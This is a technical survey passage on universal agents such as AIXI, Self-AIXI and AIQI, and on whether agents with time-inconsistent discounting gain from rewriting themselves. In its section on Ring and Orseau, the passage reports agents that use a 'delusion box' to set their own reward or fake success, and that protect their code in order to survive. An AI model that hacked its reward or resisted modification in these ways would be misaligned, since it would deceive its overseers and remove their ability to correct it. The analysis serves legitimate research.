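Whether an agent gains from rewriting itself depends on its environment, which the agent knew in the examples so far. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard model of an agent that doesn't know its environment. It has unlimited computing power, starts out knowing almost nothing, and learns to act in any environment that a computer program could describe. Researchers call AIXI and its relatives universal agents.

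### How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI considers all these environments at once and gives more weight to the simpler ones. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment ν, then ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)). A program that is ten bits longer therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. The resulting mixture is

ξ(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m)

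where a_t is the action at step t and e_t is the percept that follows it, meaning an observation together with a reward.

Suppose only two programs were possible, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total. If pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 in the first program's environment and nothing in the second's, the agent expects a reward of 0.8 from pulling it. If the agent pulls the lever and gets nothing, it rules out the first environment.

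AIXI plans by alternating maximisation and expectation. At step t it chooses the action a_t that gives the highest value of

max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m)

Each sum averages over the percepts the agent might receive, and each maximum assumes the agent will then take the best next action. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so working programs only approximate it.

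Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use this version in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where m is a fixed final step. This fixed-lifetime discounting is time-consistent, like geometric discounting. In some other versions the final step moves, so that the agent at step t always plans up to step t + m. This constant horizon is time-inconsistent.

A moving window gives an agent a reason to become less far-sighted. Suppose the agent counts only the rewards in a ten-step window that starts with the present step, and at step 10 it will have to choose between a reward of 0.2 immediately and a reward of 1 at step 11. At step 10 it would wait for the larger reward. But at step 1 it gives no weight to step 11, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to make its later self take the smaller reward.

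If the step-1 self freezes its weights, the agent will place no value on anything after step 10. Its horizon will shrink with each step until it has no preferences left, whereas a hyperbolic agent that freezes its weights grows more patient. A designer who chose a moving window to keep the agent working indefinitely would lose that benefit. However, the step-1 self would place the same value on a successor that follows its preferences up to step 10 and then returns to the moving window.

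### Why AIXI sees no value in a rewrite

AIXI with a moving window would not make either change. Every maximum in its planning formula uses the weights of the step at which it is planning, so at step 1 it expects to take the 0.2 at step 10. This makes it naive by construction. Experience doesn't correct this, because AIXI learns to predict percepts from actions but never predicts its own actions. It can repeatedly reverse its plans and still expect to carry out the next one.

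AIXI also can't represent a rewrite of itself. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as an agent that treats its policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. They compare it to a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is running their mind. AIXI's actions can change anything in the environment, but its formula for choosing actions lies outside it. In this respect AIXI resembles the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues.

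The mixture does include environments in which AIXI loses control. In one of them, pressing a button might make all its later actions ineffective, while a machine collects rewards for it by some fixed rule. This is close to what a rewrite would do, and AIXI could learn that such a button exists. But AIXI plans on taking the best action at each later step, judged by its present weights, and that action is always at least as good as whatever the machine would do. An agent that plans this way gains nothing by pressing the button just to limit its own options.

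We could try to remove the limitation by connecting AIXI's output to its own source code. *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a LessWrong post, considers this for AIXItl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, and concludes that the agent would no longer be AIXItl. A commenter replied that the agent would still be AIXItl at the first step, but would probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of self-modification.

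### Agents whose code is part of the world

Two companion papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring put the agent's code inside the environment. In one, the environment can read the code. In the other, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also change it. That paper compares four agents that plan like AIXI but have different utility functions and horizons. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device it can program to replace what it observes.

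| Agent | What it values | Weight on step k, judged at step t | Time-consistent? | What it does with the box | What it does if its code can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | 1 up to step t + m, then 0 | No | Sets its reward to 1 | Behaves like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once | 2^(t−k) | Yes | Fakes the observations that count as success | Looks for a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
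| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input | 1 up to step t + m, then 0 | No | Feeds itself predictable inputs | Tries to survive, though the box hides dangers from it |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | 1 at step t + m only | No | Avoids relying on it | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |

These horizons match Hibbard's account of the four agents.

Unlike AIXI, these agents can represent a rewrite. An action includes the program that the agent proposes to run next, and the environment then returns the program c that will actually run. The value of an action is

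v_t(h, a) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · [ w(t, k) · u(h′) + v_t(h′, c(h′)) ]

where ρ gives the agent's probabilities, h′ is the history after observation o, k is its length, and w(t, k) is the weight from the table. The term c(h′) is the action that program c will choose. If c is the agent's original program, it will make that choice with the weights of its own time, while v_t still judges the result with the weights of time t. The agent is therefore sophisticated, and it can propose a successor with different weights. Ring and Orseau don't comment on this, but their equation contains everything needed for the incentive.

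However, the equation may not determine what an inconsistent agent does. An agent with a moving window has to know what its next self will do, which depends on the self after that, and so on without end. More than one pattern of behaviour may satisfy the equation, as with the constant-horizon agent that could collect at odd or even steps.

In Ring and Orseau's argument about the reinforcement learner, the agent's only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to return nothing. The agent can set its reward to 1 at every step if it keeps its own program but gets 0 if it becomes the simpleton, so it protects its code just as a survival agent would. Since the agent can't choose any other program, the argument doesn't test whether it would change its horizon.

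The moving window creates no conflict between the agent's selves here, because a reward of 1 at every step is the best possible outcome under any weights. The agent would therefore gain nothing by freezing its horizon. But it matches the survival agent only if the simpleton is the sole alternative. If the agent could choose any program, it would accept a different successor that kept the box set to 1 just as readily, while the survival agent would reject any program but its own. A survival agent with a moving window can't settle a conflict with its later selves by rewriting itself, since the rewrite would destroy what it values.

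Ring and Orseau show that the reinforcement learner starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r per step without the box, it starts using it by the time its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 59% if r is 0.3. The argument doesn't depend on a particular horizon, and they note that their discussion also covers more general horizons.

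The goal-seeker's choice depends heavily on its impatience. Suppose it could fake success in 3 steps but would need 10 to reach the real goal. With a discount factor of 0.5, it prefers the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(−7), or 0.8%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 93%. Both versions are time-consistent, so neither has a reason to change its own impatience.

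Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that keeps investigating the real world. It also has the most inconsistent horizon, since no two of its selves care about the same date. Suppose m is 3, so each self cares only about what it will know three steps later, and the agent will choose between two experiments at step 2. One has two equally likely results and finishes at step 4. The other has four and finishes at step 5. The step-1 self wants the quick experiment, because the slow one won't be finished by step 4, but the step-2 self chooses the slow one, because it will reveal more by step 5.

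The conflict is milder than the weights suggest, because the agent still has at step 5 whatever knowledge it gained by step 4. But the step-1 self would still gain by rewriting its successor to choose the quick experiment. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent behaves as intended, but they address the delusion box and threats to the agent's code, not this conflict.

Later work made the agent even more a part of its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify. In the most extreme version, the agent is just some of the environment's data. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this version assumes enough to be a useful theory.

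*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that accept a rewrite only if they can prove it is safe. An agent whose reasoning about itself is too powerful can become logically inconsistent and approve obviously bad rewrites, while an agent whose reasoning is too weak will reject obviously good ones. An agent with time-inconsistent discounting could therefore have a good reason to freeze its weights but be unable to prove that it should.

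### A simulated agent that never starts

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulates how a universal agent that can't rewrite itself behaves under different discount functions. The agent is AIμ, which plans like AIXI but knows its true environment, so no change of plan can come from learning.

At every step, the agent can take a reward of 4, which sends it back to the start, or move one place along a path for no reward. If it moves six times in a row, it gets 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always moves along the path earns 33,000, while one that keeps taking the immediate reward earns 792.

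The agent can't work out every possible future, so it samples them with Monte Carlo tree search. Lamont and colleagues let it look 10 steps ahead and take 10,000 samples per decision for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and look 7 steps ahead with 100,000 samples for power discounting. They recorded the agent's plan at every step and counted a reversal whenever its next action differed from the one it had just planned.

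| Discounting | Settings tested | Behaviour | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Factors from 0.1 to 1 | Took the 4s up to 0.4, was erratic at 0.5, and collected the 1,000s from 0.6 | None |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1 to 3 | Collected the 1,000s below 1.8 and took the 4s from 1.8 | At every step when κ was 1.8, otherwise none |
| Power | β = 1.01 | Took the 4s for about 100 steps, then gradually switched to the 1,000s | None |

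When κ was 1.8, the agent always planned to take the 4 once and then move along the path for six steps. At the next step it made the same plan again, so it never set out and earned only 792. (The hyperbolic results come from the short conference version. The longer paper gives the two directions the other way round, which doesn't fit the formula, since a larger κ makes an agent less patient.)

The discount weights alone don't explain why the reversals appeared at κ = 1.8. At that value, setting out at once is worth 1000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100, while taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1000/(1 + 6 × 1.8), or about 88.7. An exact planner would therefore set out immediately, and would start to procrastinate only when κ reached about 8.

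The other results show the same bias towards the immediate reward. A geometric agent with a discount factor of 0.4 should value the path at 10.2 and an endless series of 4s at 6.7, but it took the 4s. The power-discounting agent should have preferred to set out at the first step, by about 164 to 144. The search may undervalue the path because a random series of six moves has only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the end. The experiment shows that a hyperbolic planner can procrastinate forever, but it is therefore weak evidence about which discount rates cause this.

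We can calculate what a rewrite would have been worth in the same environment by setting κ to 10 and counting the rewards over ten steps.

| What the agent does | Value to its first self |
|---|---|
| Sets out at once | 19.8 |
| Takes the 4 once, then sets out | 20.5 |
| Takes the 4 twice, then sets out | 18.5 |
| Never sets out | 5.1 |

A naive agent plans the second of these but ends up with the last, so binding its next self would be worth about 15.5 to it, though it sees no need to do so. A sophisticated agent can get 19.8 by setting out now, because after one step along the path the 1,000 is closer and its later selves will carry on. Binding the next self is therefore worth at most 0.7 to a sophisticated agent.

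### Agents that predict their own actions

Some later universal agents learn to predict what they will do. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes AIXI-like agents that learn models of how they will calculate future values, as a way to stop them from corrupting the source of their rewards. A time-inconsistent agent could use such a model, if it were accurate, to foresee its own reversals.

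*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) defines an agent called Self-AIXI. Besides its mixture over environments, it has a mixture over policies, which it updates by watching its own actions. It uses both to predict what will happen after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It optimises only its present action and uses the mixture over policies to predict its later ones. The paper assumes geometric discounting throughout.

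If we gave Self-AIXI hyperbolic weights that restart at every step, it should become sophisticated as it learns. Suppose it has put off the path in the simulation many times. Its self-model would then predict more delay, so waiting would look worth little more than 5.1, and it would set out at once for 19.8. It would wait only if it thought each later self had more than about a 73% chance of setting out. After setting out many times in a row, it might become that confident, delay again, and lower its estimate, so its behaviour might never settle.

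Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, but their proof would fail with time-inconsistent discounting. One step shows that if a policy's present action is always nearly the best available, given how the policy will continue, then the whole policy is nearly optimal. With geometric discounting, the losses at later steps shrink by a factor of γ each time and add up to a small total. With inconsistent discounting, a policy can meet this condition at every step and still be far from any one self's best plan, because the condition then describes an equilibrium between the agent's selves at different times. In the simulated environment with κ = 10, AIXI would procrastinate forever while Self-AIXI would set out.

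For this proof, Catt and colleagues also had to assume that the agent's policy is sensible about actions it doesn't take. The later paper *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes this assumption by making the agent act at random with a small probability, so that it keeps testing its predictions. The revised proof still assumes that all the agent's selves share one set of weights.

The same paper introduces AIQI, which has no model of its environment or its policy. AIQI uses its past actions and the discounted rewards that followed them to predict the total discounted reward that would follow each action now, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The main results assume geometric discounting. If AIQI instead calculated the totals with restarting weights, its record would already include the effects of every past reversal, so it would become sophisticated without representing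 a later self.

But learning from a record can make an agent too pessimistic about itself. In one example in the paper, an agent gets a reward of 1 if it takes the right action at every step of an episode, and 0 if it starts correctly but slips later. Any other first action guarantees a small reward, say 0.3. If AIQI learns from the record of a policy that started correctly but followed through only 15% of the time, it values a correct start at 0.15 and takes the 0.3, even though it could now follow through every time. An agent that had just frozen its weights might make the same mistake, because its record would come from a time when it couldn't yet keep to its plans.

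This also makes it hard for the agent to estimate the value of its first rewrite. A self-predicting agent can learn from experience how it behaves after a temporary commitment, such as locking an account for a week. It has no such experience of a permanent rewrite, so it has to rely on its initial assumptions about how a rewritten agent would act.

An agent can also predict its own actions without using those predictions when it plans. Wyeth and Hutter analyse "joint AIXI", which uses one simplicity-weighted mixture to predict actions and percepts together, so its own actions become evidence about what kind of world it is in. But it still plans by maximising over its later actions up to a fixed final step. With a moving window it would be just as naive as AIXI, although it could predict from its own beliefs that it won't follow the plan.

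Wyeth and Hutter also prove that joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in an environment where each percept just copies the last action, if the actions are chosen to mislead it. They don't know whether its own policy would ever produce such actions. A modified version of joint AIXI's beliefs does learn every deterministic environment.

| Agent | Discounting assumed in the paper | How it predicts its later actions | What it would be with inconsistent discounting |
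|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Fixed lifetime | Assumes the best action by present weights | Naive |
| Self-AIXI | Geometric | Uses a learned model of its policy | Sophisticated after learning |
| AIQI | Geometric, with an extension to some other consistent weights | Learns the total reward that follows each action | Sophisticated after learning |

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops agents that hold beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agents themselves. These agents predict their own actions and combine these predictions with either full planning or a policy learned from experience. An agent that planned by maximising over its later actions would stay naive about them, while one that relied on its self-predictions could become sophisticated.

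Their agents can also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. If two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so both cooperate. An agent's later selves are very similar to it, so the same reasoning could lead it to keep to its plans without rewriting itself.

Suppose a hyperbolic agent with the weights 1/(1+t) can take 16 today or 30 tomorrow, and will face the same choice again in two days. If it considers only today's choice, it takes the 16, because waiting is worth 15. But if it thinks it will make the same choice both times, taking the 16 twice is worth 16 + 16/3 = 21.3 and waiting twice is worth 15 + 7.5 = 22.5, so it waits. This removes the reason to self-modify only where choices repeat and the agent sees today's choice as evidence about the next one. Meulemans and colleagues apply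 this reasoning to other agents, so applying it to an agent's later selves extends their idea.

### One utility for a whole history

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let a universal agent maximise the expected value of almost any utility function on complete histories. When they use rewards, they attach a fixed weight to each date. The agent therefore ranks histories the same way at every date, and discounting gives it no reason to rewrite itself. This framework can't represent an agent that restarts its discount curve, because such an agent has no single utility function.

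The paper also covers programs in the mixture that stop producing percepts. We can interpret this as a chance of death, which the agent revises as it survives, like the animal with an unknown risk of death. Alternatively, the agent can treat what follows as completely unknown and assume the worst. Worst-case rules can make an agent change its plans as it learns more, but that shouldn't happen here, because Wyeth and Hutter prove that their worst-case value equals an ordinary expected utility over histories that may end early. An agent that keeps this utility function and updates its probabilities in the usual way will stick to its plan.

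Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent can procrastinate without being time-inconsistent. The agent gets a reward only the first time it presses a button, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. It doesn't discount, so its present and future selves agree that pressing later is better. If it always waits, it gets nothing. Binding itself to press at step 100 would earn it 0.99, although step 101 would be slightly better. A time-consistent agent can therefore gain from binding itself if no best plan exists. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to utility.

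### The missing theorem

No theorem appears to cover universal agents that both restart their discount curves and can rewrite themselves. Lattimore and Hutter allow any discounting but give the agent no way to change its later selves. Hibbard allows rewrites, as do Everitt and colleagues, but both use a constant discount factor. Ring and Orseau combine inconsistent horizons with code the agent can change, but their arguments are informal and they consider very few alternative programs.

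Under the rule from the previous section, an inconsistent agent gains from a free rewrite in at least one environment. This doesn't fill the gap, because a universal agent has to judge the rewrite by its average effect across its whole mixture of environments. The option of a free rewrite can't lower that average for the current self, which could always leave its successors unchanged. The average would rise if the agent gave some probability to a history after which a later self would act against the current self's wishes.

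Such histories are probably easy to find for a hyperbolic agent, because its mixture includes environments that repeatedly offer it a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. A proof would still have to show that a later self could become confident enough about what happens if it waits, even if it had always taken the small reward before.

The gain from rewriting could also be tiny at first. If the only environments with such conflicts had programs at least 100 bits longer than the simplest environment's, each would start with at most 2^(−100) times the simplest one's prior weight. Even a very small penalty for rewriting could then outweigh the benefit. The incentive would grow as the agent found evidence that it was in one of those environments. It might therefore rewrite itself only after learning for a long time, and would then freeze the discount weights it had at that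 point.
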